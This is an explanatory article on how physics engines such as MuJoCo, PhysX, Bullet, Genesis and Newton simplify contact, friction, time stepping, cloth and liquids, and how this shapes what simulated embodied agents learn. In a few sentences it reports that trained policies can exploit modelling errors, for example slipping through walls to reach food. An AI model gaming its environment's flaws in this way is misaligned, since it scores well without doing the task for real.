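# What simplified physics leaves out of simulated environments for embodied AI agents

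## What a physics engine does and what fidelity means

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, which can be a real robot or a figure in a simulated world. Much of the training happens in simulation, because robots are slow, expensive and breakable, while a simulated scene resets instantly and can run in thousands of copies at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of how simulation and reality differ, attributes four-legged robots that walk over rough ground and drones that outflew human racing champions to this kind of training.

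A physics engine is a program that calculates, in small steps of time, how simulated objects move and collide, using simplified physics. Engines can generally handle rigid bodies, which are objects treated as unable to bend, stretch or break. Deformable objects, such as cloth, rope, foam and dough, change shape when handled. Many engines represent these objects and liquids crudely or leave them out. These simplifications affect what an agent can learn in the simulated world and whether that learning is useful outside it.

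Take an agent with a simple animal-like body in a bare room. Food sits on a ledge, out of reach, and a box stands on the floor. If the agent pushes the box towards the food, as far as the foot of the ledge, it can climb up and eat. The learned rule by which the agent turns what it senses into actions is its policy. Under reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase a reward signal, the policy starts with more or less random movement. The training program gives a reward whenever the agent reaches the food, and adjusts the policy so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. In symbols, training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

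J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that can happen to the agent in its world, and the physics engine determines what can happen.

### One update of the world

A physics engine repeats the same short cycle for as long as the simulation runs. In MuJoCo, an engine common in robotics research, the steps of the cycle run in a fixed order, which the *Simulation* chapter of its documentation describes function by function.

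First the engine reads the agent's action, usually a set of forces or targets for the joints. It then uses the current positions to work out where every part of every body is and which shapes touch. This stage, which includes collision detection, typically takes the most processor time. Next, the engine's solver computes forces that satisfy its contact and material rules. These forces must keep the agent's paws out of the box and the box out of the floor, and resist sliding. The engine adds them to gravity and the agent's own effort to get each body's acceleration.

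Suppose the box has a mass of 2 kg and the agent pushes it horizontally with 10 newtons. Suppose also that the friction coefficient, the ratio of the greatest friction force to the force pressing two surfaces together, is 0.4. The box presses on the floor with 19.6 newtons, so friction cancels 7.8 of the agent's 10 newtons. The remaining 2.2 newtons accelerate the box at about 1.1 metres per second squared.

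The engine then moves the world forward by one time step, the interval of simulated time between two updates. A simple and common rule for a step of length h is

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

In the robot-training example in Arm's *Run and Understand a Sample Robot Simulation with Isaac Sim*, h is 5 milliseconds. One update adds about 5 millimetres per second to the box's speed and moves it about three hundredths of a millimetre. After 200 updates, or one simulated second, the box has travelled roughly half a metre.

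Finally, a renderer draws the scene from the agent's viewpoint, and the policy turns the image into the next action. This doesn't have to happen at every step. In Arm's example, the policy acts on every fourth step, or 50 times a second. The example runs 1,024 copies of the scene in parallel by default.

Real motion is continuous, but the rule above holds the acceleration constant for 5 milliseconds, during which real contacts can form, slip and break. Shorter steps generally reduce the error, but halving the step doubles the number of updates, and training may need very many.

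### The engines in use

NVIDIA's PhysX is perhaps the most widely used physics engine. According to Unity's *Built-in 3D physics*, it is the default for 3D physics in the Unity game engine, which developers have used to build research environments such as Animal-AI, a collection of animal cognition tests. PhysX also runs the physics in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and in Isaac Lab, the training framework built on Isaac Sim. Emo Todorov's group at the University of Washington introduced another engine, MuJoCo, in 2012, and Google DeepMind took it over in 2021. Its developers update it often. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) lists six releases between April and July 2026.

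Most researchers who use Erwin Coumans's Bullet do so through PyBullet, a 2017 version for Python. In *A Survey*, a comparison of simulators for robot learning, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025) place Bullet slightly behind some rivals in fidelity and features, and attribute its popularity to being free, light and easy to use. Genesis began as an academic project in December 2024. Now called Genesis World and backed by a company, it combines rigid bodies, soft solids and particle-based materials in a single scene (Genesis AI, *What is Genesis World*).

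Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA created Newton, the newest of the five, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2025) as an open-source project. Newton's primary backend is a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics chips, so it is not fully separate from the other engines. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for Isaac Sim 6.2, from late 2026, list both Newton 1.6.1 and MuJoCo 3.12.0 as components, with PhysX still the default. Readers therefore cannot tell which physics engine was used if an experimenter reports only that an agent was trained "in Isaac Sim".

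### Absent, approximate and spurious physics

A phenomenon is absent when nothing in the engine represents it. If the designer wants to flood the room in an engine without liquids, they can paint a blue surface across the floor, but the box will not float on it. Of the ten simulators that Long and colleagues compared in 2025, six supported deformable objects and four supported fluids of some kind. Two of those four, Webots and Gazebo, supported simple fluid effects such as buoyancy and drag, with limited accuracy.

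Sometimes a simulator lacks features that its physics engine has. Newton on its own can simulate cables and cloth, but according to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Newton Engine Cable (Cosserat Rod) Example (cable_twist) Support*, the copy of Newton inside Isaac Sim 6.0.1 handled only rigid bodies, jointed structures and basic collision shapes. Developers also add missing features over time. In July 2026, MuJoCo gained a setting for sticky materials that lets a contact hold surfaces together until the force pulling them apart exceeds a chosen limit.

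Physics is approximate when the engine represents a phenomenon but uses a simplified rule or a wrong number. In the case of friction, engines replace the real contact between two surfaces with a few contact points and a formula, and someone has to supply the coefficient. Even a correct coefficient can give different results in different engines. According to Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison*, a guide for moving tasks between engines, PhysX can grip harder than the graphics-chip version of MuJoCo at the same friction setting. PhysX also suppresses the bounce of anything that lands at less than about half a metre per second. This stops feet from jittering on flat ground, but it is wrong for objects that should bounce, such as a marble.

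Small errors of this sort can have large effects. If the friction coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the same 10-newton push moves the box about 5 centimetres in the first second instead of half a metre. At 0.6, the push does not move the box at all.

Spurious physics, also called an artefact, is behaviour that appears in the simulation but not in the real world. Artefacts can be hard to remove, as MuJoCo's treatment of spinning objects in 2026 shows. In April the developers introduced a rule that conserves the energy of freely spinning bodies when no outside force twists them. In May they restricted it because it added energy to bodies that were touching something, such as a box tumbling across the floor, or moving through a fluid. In July they replaced it with a rule that prevents this energy gain but slows tumbling bodies slightly. The developers advise anyone who needs accurate long-run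 tumbling in a vacuum to choose a different integration method.

These failings can overlap. An engine that treats a cardboard box as rigid approximates how it slides but doesn't model how it dents. The distinction is still useful because each failing affects a learner differently. Absent physics removes behaviours, while an artefact can add one that works only in that simulator. Approximate physics mostly changes how much force or time a behaviour takes, though it can also prevent the behaviour entirely, as with the immovable box. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may score very well in simulation simply by exploiting modelling errors.

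### From missing physics to missing behaviour

If a policy starts with no knowledge of the world and changes only in response to reward inside one simulated world, it is shaped only by events the engine can produce. A material missing from the engine therefore limits what the policy can learn. If the engine has no rope, the agent never drags the box by a rope, so it is never rewarded for doing so, and training never makes that behavior more likely.

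The formula for J(π) leads to the same conclusion. Two policies could behave identically in the ropeless room but differ in how they would treat a rope, with one pulling it and the other ignoring it. Their expected returns in the ropeless room are equal, so training has no basis for choosing the better one. An action that an object makes possible, such as pushing, pouring or pulling, is called an affordance. Removing a material from the world also removes its affordances and every behaviour that depends on them.

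Reward further limits what an agent learns. If the room contains a rope but the box is easy to push, the agent may never learn to use the rope, because pushing the box already leads to food. An agent can only learn to use a material that the engine simulates, but simulating the material doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to use it.

The argument is easy to overstate, and much depends on what "needs" means. A policy that has only ever pushed rigid boxes may do well enough with a sack of rice, since a sack also moves when pushed. But the policy cannot have learned from reward anything that depends on how the sack differs from a box, such as the way it sags over an edge.

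The other weak point is the assumption that an agent learns only from reward in one world, which is false of many current robots. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, describes systems that draw on language models, pretrained visual models, demonstrations from other robots and feedback from real use. Any of these could supply knowledge of rope that the simulator lacked. But Gao and colleagues point out that an image can reveal an object's shape and leave its mass and friction uncertain, and that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it. A small push can show how an object responds to force. This suggests that outside data will more easily give an agent the idea of pulling a rope than a sense of how hard to pull, though the balance surely depends on the data.

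### Fidelity to what?

Fidelity is how closely simulated motion matches real motion in the respects a task depends on. It is easy to confuse with visual realism because a human observer sees only the picture. Simulators produce motion and images separately. *Isaac Lab* (2025) uses PhysX for motion and the RTX renderer for photorealistic images, and Genesis World offers three renderers for the same physics. In the comparison by Long and colleagues, Isaac Lab had ray tracing, a technique for lifelike light and reflection, but no built-in fluids, so it could show an agent a realistic glass of water without simulating how the water pours.

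Visual realism does matter to an agent that finds the box through a camera and will later have to find a real one. It matters not at all to an agent that receives the coordinates of the box directly. Aljalbout and colleagues accordingly split the reality gap, the difference between simulation and the real world that makes a policy behave differently in each, into several parts. The perception gap concerns what the sensors report. The dynamics gap concerns how things move, and they define it as

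G = E[ D( T_sim(·|s,a) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) ) ]

T is what happens next when the agent takes action a in situation s, once in the simulator and once in reality, and D is any measure of how far the two outcomes differ. E averages over the situations and actions that come up in the real environment, so an error in a situation that never comes up adds nothing to the gap. For example, leaving water out of the engine adds nothing if the agent only ever pushes its box across a dry floor, but it would add to the gap if a roof leak made the floor wet.

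The same error can also make one policy fail while another still succeeds. Suppose the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.4 and the real floor 0.5. One agent has learned to give the box a single hard shove, so that it leaves the paws at 2 metres per second. In simulation the box slides 51 centimetres and stops at the ledge. On the real floor it stops after 41, and the agent may no longer be able to reach the food. Another agent has learned to keep pushing, with strength to spare, until it sees the box touch the wall. It takes a little longer on the real floor but still gets the food. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in reality the performance gap, and they hold that copying real dynamics exactly is neither achievable nor necessary for making that gap small.

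It is often fairer to compare the spread of outcomes in simulation with the spread in reality than to require a simulated object to follow the exact path of a real one. MuJoCo's manual notes that in many physical systems, tiny numerical differences grow exponentially from step to step until two runs of the same model diverge. If the box is tipped down a flight of stairs, for example, it may land in different places in two simulations run in the same engine.

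The performance gap can also be small for an agent that performs badly. An agent that never touches the box scores zero in both simulation and the real world, so its gap is zero. A small gap is a good sign only when the simulation score is high.

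## How engines calculate contact between rigid objects

When an agent pushes a box across the floor, the physics engine has to calculate the floor's upward push on the box and the friction between them. These forces and the box's motion depend on each other. Classical mechanics has laws that relate force and motion for perfectly rigid bodies, but solving them takes a lot of computation, so nearly every engine uses a simplified version. Each simplification distorts motion in its own way.

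### The laws of rigid contact

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, compared the methods of the main engines by reprogramming them on a common base. Their account starts from the equation of motion for one time step of length h:

M (v′ − v) = h F + Jᵀ λ

Here v and v′ are the velocities of the bodies before and after the step, and M stands for their masses. For the 2 kg box, M is 2. For an agent with jointed legs, M is a matrix, because a push on a paw also moves the rest of the leg. F combines the forces the engine already has, namely the agent's effort, gravity and the effects of rotation. The unknown is λ, the contact impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The matrix J converts the velocities of the bodies into velocities at the points where they touch. Its transpose, Jᵀ, converts impulses at those points into pushes on the bodies.

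Each contact point has its own λ, with a part λ_N perpendicular to the surfaces and a part λ_T along them. The relative velocity of the two surfaces after the step, c = J v′, splits the same way into a perpendicular part c_N, which is positive when the surfaces separate, and a sliding part c_T.

The no-penetration law, or Signorini condition, says that for surfaces in contact

λ_N ≥ 0,  c_N ≥ 0,  λ_N × c_N = 0

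The contact conditions allow surfaces to push on each other but never pull, and they prevent touching surfaces from moving into each other. They also require the contact force, the separation speed or both to be zero, so no force acts between surfaces that are moving apart.

Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed proportion of the perpendicular force:

‖λ_T‖ ≤ μ λ_N

where μ is the friction coefficient and ‖λ_T‖ is the size of the friction impulse. Drawn in three dimensions, the forces that satisfy this limit fill a cone standing on its tip at the contact point, and a larger μ makes the cone wider. If the box slides, friction takes its largest permitted value and points directly against the motion:

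λ_T = −μ λ_N c_T / ‖c_T‖

This last rule is the maximum dissipation principle, since no other permitted force would remove energy from the box faster.

Together, the laws allow each contact to stick, slide or separate. Which case applies depends on the velocity after the step, which depends on the forces, which in turn depend on the case. A box resting on four corners has 81 possible combinations of cases, and a scene with twenty contacts has about 3.5 billion. Engines don't try them one by one, but the full problem, called a nonlinear complementarity problem, is not convex, so a solver that improves its answer step by step isn't guaranteed to reach a solution.

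### A pyramid instead of a cone

An old shortcut replaces the round cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided. The flat sides turn Coulomb's law into a few linear inequalities, and mathematicians have had methods for such problems since the 1960s. Le Lidec and colleagues list four open-source engines that use this approach: Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART.

In cross-section, the friction cone is a circle and the pyramid is a square. The square either fits inside the circle, touching it at the corners, or surrounds it, touching it at the midpoints of the sides. Either way, friction is correct along two perpendicular axes and wrong between them. Halfway between those axes, the inner square allows 29% too little friction (1/√2 of the correct amount), and the outer square allows 41% too much (√2 times the correct amount).

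Friction on the agent's box should cancel 7.8 newtons of the 10-newton push, whatever the direction. If the agent pushes along the diagonal in an engine with the inner pyramid, friction cancels only 5.5 newtons and the box accelerates twice as fast as it should. With the outer pyramid, the friction limit along the diagonal is 11.1 newtons, so the box doesn't move. The agent could then learn that the box moves when pushed towards the north wall but not towards the corner.

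Both forms are in use. Le Lidec and colleagues' formula describes the outer pyramid. The pyramids in *Computation*, the MuJoCo documentation's chapter on the underlying mathematics, and Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* lie inside the cone. MuJoCo also offers the true cone.

The pyramid also bends the paths of sliding objects. The solver still selects the force that removes the most energy, and on the pyramid's square cross-section that force is generally at a corner. Suppose the box slides at 10 degrees to one of the axes. With the outer pyramid, friction slows the forward and sideways motion at the same rate, so the smaller sideways motion stops first and the box turns onto the axis. With the inner pyramid, friction acts only along that axis until the forward and sideways speeds are equal, so the box turns onto the diagonal. Le Lidec and colleagues saw a bias of this kind when they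 launched a cube in a straight line and it drifted sideways. A pyramid with more sides reduces the error but requires more computation.

### Stopping the solver early

Even with flat sides, the forces at different contacts depend on one another. The most common way to solve for them is projected Gauss-Seidel. The solver visits one contact at a time and sets its force to the value that would be right if all the other forces were already right. If that force breaks the contact laws, for example by pulling the objects together, the solver moves it to the nearest permitted value. After visiting every contact, it starts again. Each sweep takes little computation, and the engine can stop after any sweep and use the forces it has so far.

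How good those forces are depends heavily on the scene. Take two boxes in a stack, and suppose the solver starts from zero. It first finds a floor force that holds up the lower box alone. Then it finds the force between the boxes, which presses the lower box down again, so on the next sweep it has to raise the floor force. If the lower box has mass m₁ and the upper box m₂, the floor force after k sweeps is this fraction of the correct one:

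1 − (m₂ / (m₁ + m₂))ᵏ

When the stacked boxes weigh the same, ten solver sweeps produce 99.9% of the force needed to support the stack. This falls to 61% when the upper box is ten times heavier and to less than 10% when it is a hundred times heavier, so the stack sinks into the floor. Engines reduce this error by starting each time step with the forces calculated in the previous one, which works well for a stack at rest but less well when contacts keep changing.

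Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000 kg cube resting on a 1 g cube, and the methods that treat contacts one by one failed to converge even within 10,000 iterations. Less extreme differences in mass are common. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, explains that grasping is hard for these solvers because the object is much lighter than the hand and many contacts persist at once, most of them close to slipping. Walking is easier for them because the robot makes and breaks only a few contacts with ground far heavier than itself.

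PhysX uses a related method called Temporal Gauss-Seidel. It divides the time step into smaller pieces and updates the motion between sweeps, rather than sweeping repeatedly over a single instant. It also works largely on positions, moving overlapping objects apart and then adjusting their velocities to match. This is stable and fast, and it suits graphics chips. *CRISP* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested it through Isaac Sim on a stack of blocks that grew heavier towards the top. When each block was 10 times as heavy as the one beneath, the stack stood with slight bouncing, but at 100 times it became unstable.

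Some position-based solvers have a rounding problem. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (Abderezaei, Nechyporenko et al., 2026) examines position-based bodies made of particles, where the solver finds velocity by subtracting the old position from the new one and dividing by the time step. The two positions are almost equal, so the division magnifies any rounding error. For an object 10 metres from the origin, 32-bit numbers are about a thousandth of a millimetre apart, which can cause a velocity error of up to about a millimetre per second with a 1-millisecond step. These errors accumulate from step to step. The paper's method avoids this by adding each small correction directly to the velocity. The paper does not report tests of PhysX's rigid bodies, which may not drift in the same way.

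### Slightly soft contacts

MuJoCo's developers took another route. They let contacts give a little, and the result is a problem with exactly one answer. MuJoCo's documentation names a 2014 paper by Todorov as the fuller account of the theory. The engine looks for the contact forces f, inside the friction cone, that minimise

½ fᵀ (A + R) f + fᵀ (a₀ − a_ref)

A describes how much a force at one contact accelerates every contact. The term a₀ is the acceleration the contacts would have without any contact force, and a_ref is the acceleration that a spring and damper would produce to remove any overlap. Because the softness, R, is always greater than zero, the function is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which solvers can find quickly and reliably. By default, MuJoCo uses Newton's method, which uses the function's curvature to choose each step and treats all the contacts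 together.

Other engines use the same approach. Drake, an engine for robotics research, also solves a convex problem. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes soft contact as deliberate, because it keeps the simulation stable at time steps where a solver for hard contacts would "explode".

Softness has a price in a grasp. Suppose two heavy fingertips hold a light object between them, and friction at each fingertip carries half its weight. In MuJoCo's equations the softness times the force equals a_ref minus the actual acceleration of the contact. With the round cone there is no spring along the surface, only a damper, so a_ref is −b times the slip speed, where b is the damping. If the object moves steadily, its acceleration is zero and

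slip speed = R f / b

In this model, friction acts only while surfaces slip. MuJoCo sets R through a number d between 0 and 1, roughly as (1 − d)/d divided by the mass of the object. With d = 0.95 and a damping of 100 per second, a held object creeps downwards at about 2.6 millimetres per second whatever its mass, or 2.6 centimetres in ten seconds. A real object held well within the friction limit would not slip. A policy trained on long holds might therefore learn to keep adjusting its grip when a real robot would not need to.

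MuJoCo's developers acknowledge that slip is inherent to soft contact, and offer an extra pass, called NoSlip, that recalculates friction without the softness. They describe it as an ad hoc correction that occasionally causes instability. It also doesn't always stop a gripper from dropping an object. *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, reports that MuJoCo with NoSlip kept hold of the object in 4 of 90 trials when the simulated gripper was shaken violently.

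A second distortion comes from the convex form itself. The full contact laws can be written as a single condition if μ‖c_T‖ is added to the separation speed, a term named after Géry de Saxcé. *Kamino* (2026), which describes an engine for graphics chips, explains that this term keeps a sliding contact closed, neither lifting nor sinking. Convex models leave it out. Their condition for a sliding contact then becomes

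c_N = μ ‖c_T‖

For the agent's box, sliding at 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.4, this requires the box to leave the floor at 0.8 metres per second. But the box settles at a small height, h μ ‖c_T‖, and glides there with friction still acting on it. With a time step h of 2 milliseconds, the height is 1.6 millimetres. Halving the step halves the height, and a box that isn't sliding doesn't float.

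Lee and colleagues produced both effects in MuJoCo with a block on a 30-degree slope. When friction was too weak to hold the block, it slid but also lifted off the surface. When friction was just strong enough to hold it, the block still crept downhill.

MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact by replying that hard contact is an approximation too. All real materials deform, engineers often make the parts of a robot that touch things soft on purpose, and an object pushed sideways on a soft surface rises a little as it starts to slide. Le Lidec and colleagues accept softness when it represents a property of the material, but they object that MuJoCo derives R from the masses in the scene to make the problem easier to solve, and they call the result a "numerical trick". They seem to be right about the default settings, since the stiffness of rubber or steel doesn't depend on the mass of the object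 resting on it. But a user who measures a real contact can adjust MuJoCo's settings to resemble it, which a purely hard model doesn't allow.

The choice of contact model matters more in practice when objects slide more. Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same walking controller for a four-legged robot on several contact models. The choice hardly affected the robot's speed on flat ground with good grip, but on bumpy, slippery ground the speeds soon diverged.

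### Engines that solve the full problem, and one that doesn't iterate

Some newer engines return to the unsimplified contact laws. *Dojo* (2022) keeps hard contact and the exact friction cone. It first solves a smoothed version of the problem, then reduces the smoothing in stages. *Kamino* solves the full laws on graphics chips, and the Newton engine includes it as one of several interchangeable solvers.

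CRISP, an engine built by Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University, uses the augmented Lagrangian method. It solves a softened contact problem, measures how far the answer breaks the hard contact laws, adds a correction for that error and solves again. The first round resembles MuJoCo's calculation, and the later rounds remove most of the softness. In the developers' own tests against MuJoCo 3.4.0 and Isaac Sim 4.5.0, the block on the slope slid or stuck as it should in CRISP, and the top-heavy stack stood at both mass ratios. CRISP's more accurate solver needs a lot of computation for systems with many moving parts, and its faster one let the threads of a simulated bolt and nut overlap by up to a millimetre.

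Borse, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ComFree-Sim*, went in the opposite direction and removed the iterative solver. Their engine first predicts the velocities the bodies would have if there were no contacts. For each contact and each of several directions along the surface it then calculates

s = c_N − μ × (slip speed in that direction)

and applies an impulse in proportion to

max(0, −K (s h + φ) − D s)

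where φ is the gap between the surfaces, negative if they overlap, and K and D are a stiffness and a damping. For a box at rest, gravity makes the predicted c_N slightly negative, every direction gives the same result, and the sideways parts cancel, leaving an upward push. If the box slides east, s is lowest for the eastward direction. The largest impulse therefore comes from there, and it points up and to the west. One formula covers sticking, sliding and coming apart, and there is nothing to repeat.

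The calculation for each contact uses only that contact's values, so a graphics chip can handle thousands at once. Borse and colleagues measured two to three times the throughput of MuJoCo's graphics-chip version in crowded scenes, with similar physical accuracy. This independence is also a weakness, because in a tall stack the calculation for the bottom contact can't account for the load above it within a single step. The load affects that contact only over later steps, as the boxes sink and slow, so heavy stacks probably need careful tuning of K and D.

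### Shapes made of convex pieces

Collision detection is much easier for convex shapes, which have no hollows or holes. MuJoCo displays a detailed mesh as designed, but normally calculates collisions using the mesh's convex hull, the shape that a wrapping stretched tightly around it would have.

Wrapping a bowl in this way fills in its hollow. If the designer puts food in the bowl, the food starts inside solid material and the engine pushes it out. A ring loses its hole, so the agent can't hook it with a stick, and a mug loses the space behind its handle. The camera image still shows these openings, so an agent that relies on vision sees openings it can't use.

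The usual way to preserve an object's hollow is to build the object from several convex pieces, such as a ring of wedges and a base for a bowl. This adds contacts and leaves small seams. Another way is to use a signed distance field, a function that gives the distance from any point to the nearest surface and is negative inside the object. PhysX computes these fields on a grid of small cells, which blurs detail finer than the cells. MuJoCo accepts exact formulas for them, but it searches for contacts from a limited number of starting points and can miss some.

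Lee and colleagues compared MuJoCo and Isaac Sim by simulating the insertion of a peg 5 centimetres wide into a hole with 0.05 to 0.2 millimetres of clearance. In MuJoCo, the peg and hole overlapped by 0.8 to 1.3 millimetres on average, several times the clearance. The researchers attribute this partly to missed contacts and partly to soft ones. In Isaac Sim, the overlap stayed below 0.05 millimetres at the two looser fits, but the insertion failed at the tightest. Success at this task in MuJoCo would be weak evidence that an agent could insert a real peg.

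Replacing surfaces with contact points also distorts grasping. A real fingertip resists twisting because it touches an object over a patch of skin. A single contact point provides no such resistance, so an object held between two simulated fingertips can swing like a pendulum. MuJoCo has an optional torsional friction setting that adds this resistance, and its developers say it can make simulated grasps much more stable.

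### What happens between time steps

Most engines check for contacts only at the end of each step. A ball flying at 10 metres per second moves 16.7 centimetres in 1/60 of a second, a common step length in games. If the ball is 10 centimetres across and the wall is 1 centimetre thick, the two overlap only while the ball's centre is within a stretch of 11 centimetres. The engine therefore misses the contact in about one throw out of three, and the ball passes through the wall. When the engine does detect an overlap, the ball's centre may already be past the middle of the wall, and the shortest way out is then on the far side.

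With a time step of 2 milliseconds, the ball moves 2 centimetres per step, and the engine always detects its collision with the wall. A 5-millimetre pellet at the same speed still passes through the wall about a quarter of the time. Thicker walls make this less likely, and many engines can also check the whole path of a fast object, which takes more computing time. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has an incentive to find a way through the wall if there is food behind it.

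The error is less visible in slower contacts. A box that lands at 2 metres per second can sink up to a centimetre into the floor in a 5-millisecond step before the engine detects the contact. The engine then has to push the box out, and if it pushes too quickly, the box pops into the air. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* distinguishes this overlap, which grows with speed and step length, from the overlap due to soft contacts and the overlap left by a solver that stopped early. Shorter steps reduce the first kind but don't remove the overlap due to soft contacts.

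Stiff springs and motors also limit the length of the time step, because the calculation can overshoot further each step until the simulation diverges. In September 2026 MuJoCo gained an experimental integrator that evaluates these forces at the end of the step instead of the beginning, together with the contact forces. Springs then stay stable at steps far longer than the old limit, but the method damps the motion more as the step gets longer.

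MuJoCo's developers call the time step perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust, but published experiments often don't report it. Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA framework, used a time step of 1/120 of a second for a simulated robot hand, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the paper on Isaac Gym's successor, Isaac Lab, gives no physics time step for any task.

### When the laws give no single answer

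Even with a perfect solver and tiny steps, the laws of rigid contact would leave some results undetermined. The simplest example is a box at rest. The floor must support its weight of 19.6 newtons, but the laws don't determine how the four corners share the load. Each could carry 4.9 newtons, or two opposite corners could carry 9.8 newtons each and the others nothing. In reality, the split depends on tiny deformations of the box and floor, which rigid bodies can't have by definition.

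The box stays still in either case, so the difference matters only when something uses the force values. An agent with pressure sensors in its paws would receive readings that depend on the solver. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers that handle contacts one at a time can add friction forces at the corners that pull against each other, as if to stretch the cube, without moving it. One advantage of modeling contact as soft is that it gives a single distribution of forces.

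When rigid objects slide against each other with friction, the equations for the contact force can have no solution or more than one. This problem, called Painlevé's paradox, can occur when someone pushes a stick of chalk across a blackboard at certain angles with enough friction. Engines with hard contact avoid it by calculating the total impulse over a time step, which allows velocity to change suddenly when no finite force satisfies the equations.

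When several impacts happen at once, the rigid-body laws don't determine the resulting motion. Take a Newton's cradle with three equal steel balls that lose no energy. The first ball arrives at 1 metre per second and strikes the second, which is already touching the third. If an engine handles the impacts one pair at a time, the first ball stops and passes its speed to the second, which passes it to the third, which leaves at 1 metre per second. If the engine instead handles both contacts at once and requires each pair to separate as fast as it approached, the first ball bounces back at 1/3 of a metre per second and the other two move off together at 2/3. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy. A real cradle behaves much more like the first outcome because the shock takes time to travel through steel, a delay that the rigid-body laws leave out.

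Handling impacts in succession can also give wrong results. Suppose the middle ball is twice as heavy and the outer balls strike it from both sides at 1 metre per second. If the engine treats the left impact first, then the right, and continues until no balls are approaching each other, the left ball leaves at 0.48 metres per second and the right ball at 1.22. If it starts with the right impact, the speeds swap. The collision is symmetrical, so the difference in speeds comes only from the order in which the program lists the impacts.

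Halm and Posa (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*, argue that such cases are common in robotics. When a dropped phone lands almost flat, for example, the corner that touches first determines which way it turns, and a difference too small to measure determines which corner that is. Their model returns a set of possible velocities after an impact instead of one. In the follow-up, *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021), they warn that simple models of uncertainty often can't replace this set. If the phone may turn left or right, random variation around the average of the two would mostly produce a phone that doesn't turn.

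## How liquids, cloth, soft bodies and ropes are simulated

Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, three for each. A towel needs many more because its parts can move separately. *XPBD* (Macklin, Müller and Chentanez, 2016) simulated a fairly coarse cloth as a grid of 64 by 64 points. The points' positions alone take 12,288 numbers, and about 24,000 constraints keep neighbouring points at the right distances.

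These numbers also depend on one another, since a tug at one corner eventually moves every point. *MGPBD* (2025) reports that when a solver uses a direct method to treat all the equations at once, its running time can grow with the cube of the number of unknowns. A cloth with twice as many points could take eight times as long. Long running time is the main reason so many simulators leave these materials out. Another reason is that a solver suited to cloth may not suit water, so a developer who wants both often has to build two solvers and connect them to the one for rigid bodies.

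### Position-based dynamics

One of the cheapest methods for cloth comes from video games. In Müller, Heidelberger and colleagues (2006), in *Position Based Dynamics*, the solver skips the forces inside the material and moves its points directly. In each time step of length h, it first lets every point fly freely from its old position x:

p = x + h v + h² g

Here v is the point's velocity and g is the acceleration of gravity. The solver then works through a list of constraints and shifts the points to satisfy each one in turn. For two points that should be a distance d apart, the error is C = |p₁ − p₂| − d, and the corrections are

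Δp₁ = −k C n × w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

Δp₂ = +k C n × w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)

where w is 1 divided by the point's mass, so the lighter point moves further. The direction n runs from the second point to the first, and k is a stiffness between 0 and 1. The solver sweeps through the list several times, as in projected Gauss-Seidel. Finally, it sets each point's velocity to the distance the point moved divided by h.

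For cloth, the list contains the lengths of the threads and, to resist bending, the angles between neighbouring triangles. The method is fast and rarely becomes unstable, even with long time steps. *WorldComposer* (2026), a system that builds training scenes for robots, uses it for garments and pouring water. SoftGym, a set of robot tasks with cloth, rope and liquids, also uses it.

Its weakness is that k is not a property of any material. A single constraint keeps a fraction (1 − k)ⁿ of its error after n sweeps, so more sweeps make the cloth stiffer. The time step matters as well. Suppose a weight hangs at rest from one simulated thread. In every step gravity pulls the weight down by h²g and the solver pulls it back up by the same amount, which happens when the stretch is

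s = h² g × (1 − k)ⁿ / (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ)

With k = 0.1, one sweep and 60 steps per second, the thread stretches by 24.5 millimetres. With ten sweeps it stretches by 1.5 millimetres. If the developer keeps one sweep but halves the time step, perhaps to improve contacts elsewhere in the scene, the stretch falls to 6.1 millimetres, which makes the thread four times stiffer. The formula doesn't include the mass of the weight, so a kettle stretches the thread as much as a teaspoon does.

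Müller and colleagues suggested replacing k with 1 − (1 − k)^(1/n), which cancels the effect of n for a single constraint, but they noted that the stiffness still depends on the time step. The correction also fails when many constraints interact. In a test in *Position-Based Nonlinear Gauss-Seidel for Quasistatic Hyperelasticity* (2023), a soft bar clamped at one end should have sagged under gravity, but it straightened as the number of sweeps rose, until it was rigid.

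### How XPBD fixes the stiffness

XPBD, or extended position-based dynamics, replaces k with a compliance α, the inverse of an ordinary stiffness in newtons per metre. The solver keeps a running total λ of the corrections at each constraint, starting from zero in every time step, and changes it by

Δλ = (−C − α̃ λ) / (w₁ + w₂ + α̃),  where α̃ = α / h²

The first point then moves by w₁ Δλ n and the second by −w₂ Δλ n. The term α̃λ makes the solver stop correcting once the constraint pulls as hard as a real spring would at that stretch. For the hanging weight, the same reasoning as before now gives

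s = α m g

This is Hooke's law, which does not depend on the time step or the number of solver sweeps. A thread with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre stretches by 9.8 millimetres under a 1-kilogram load and twice as far under 2 kilograms.

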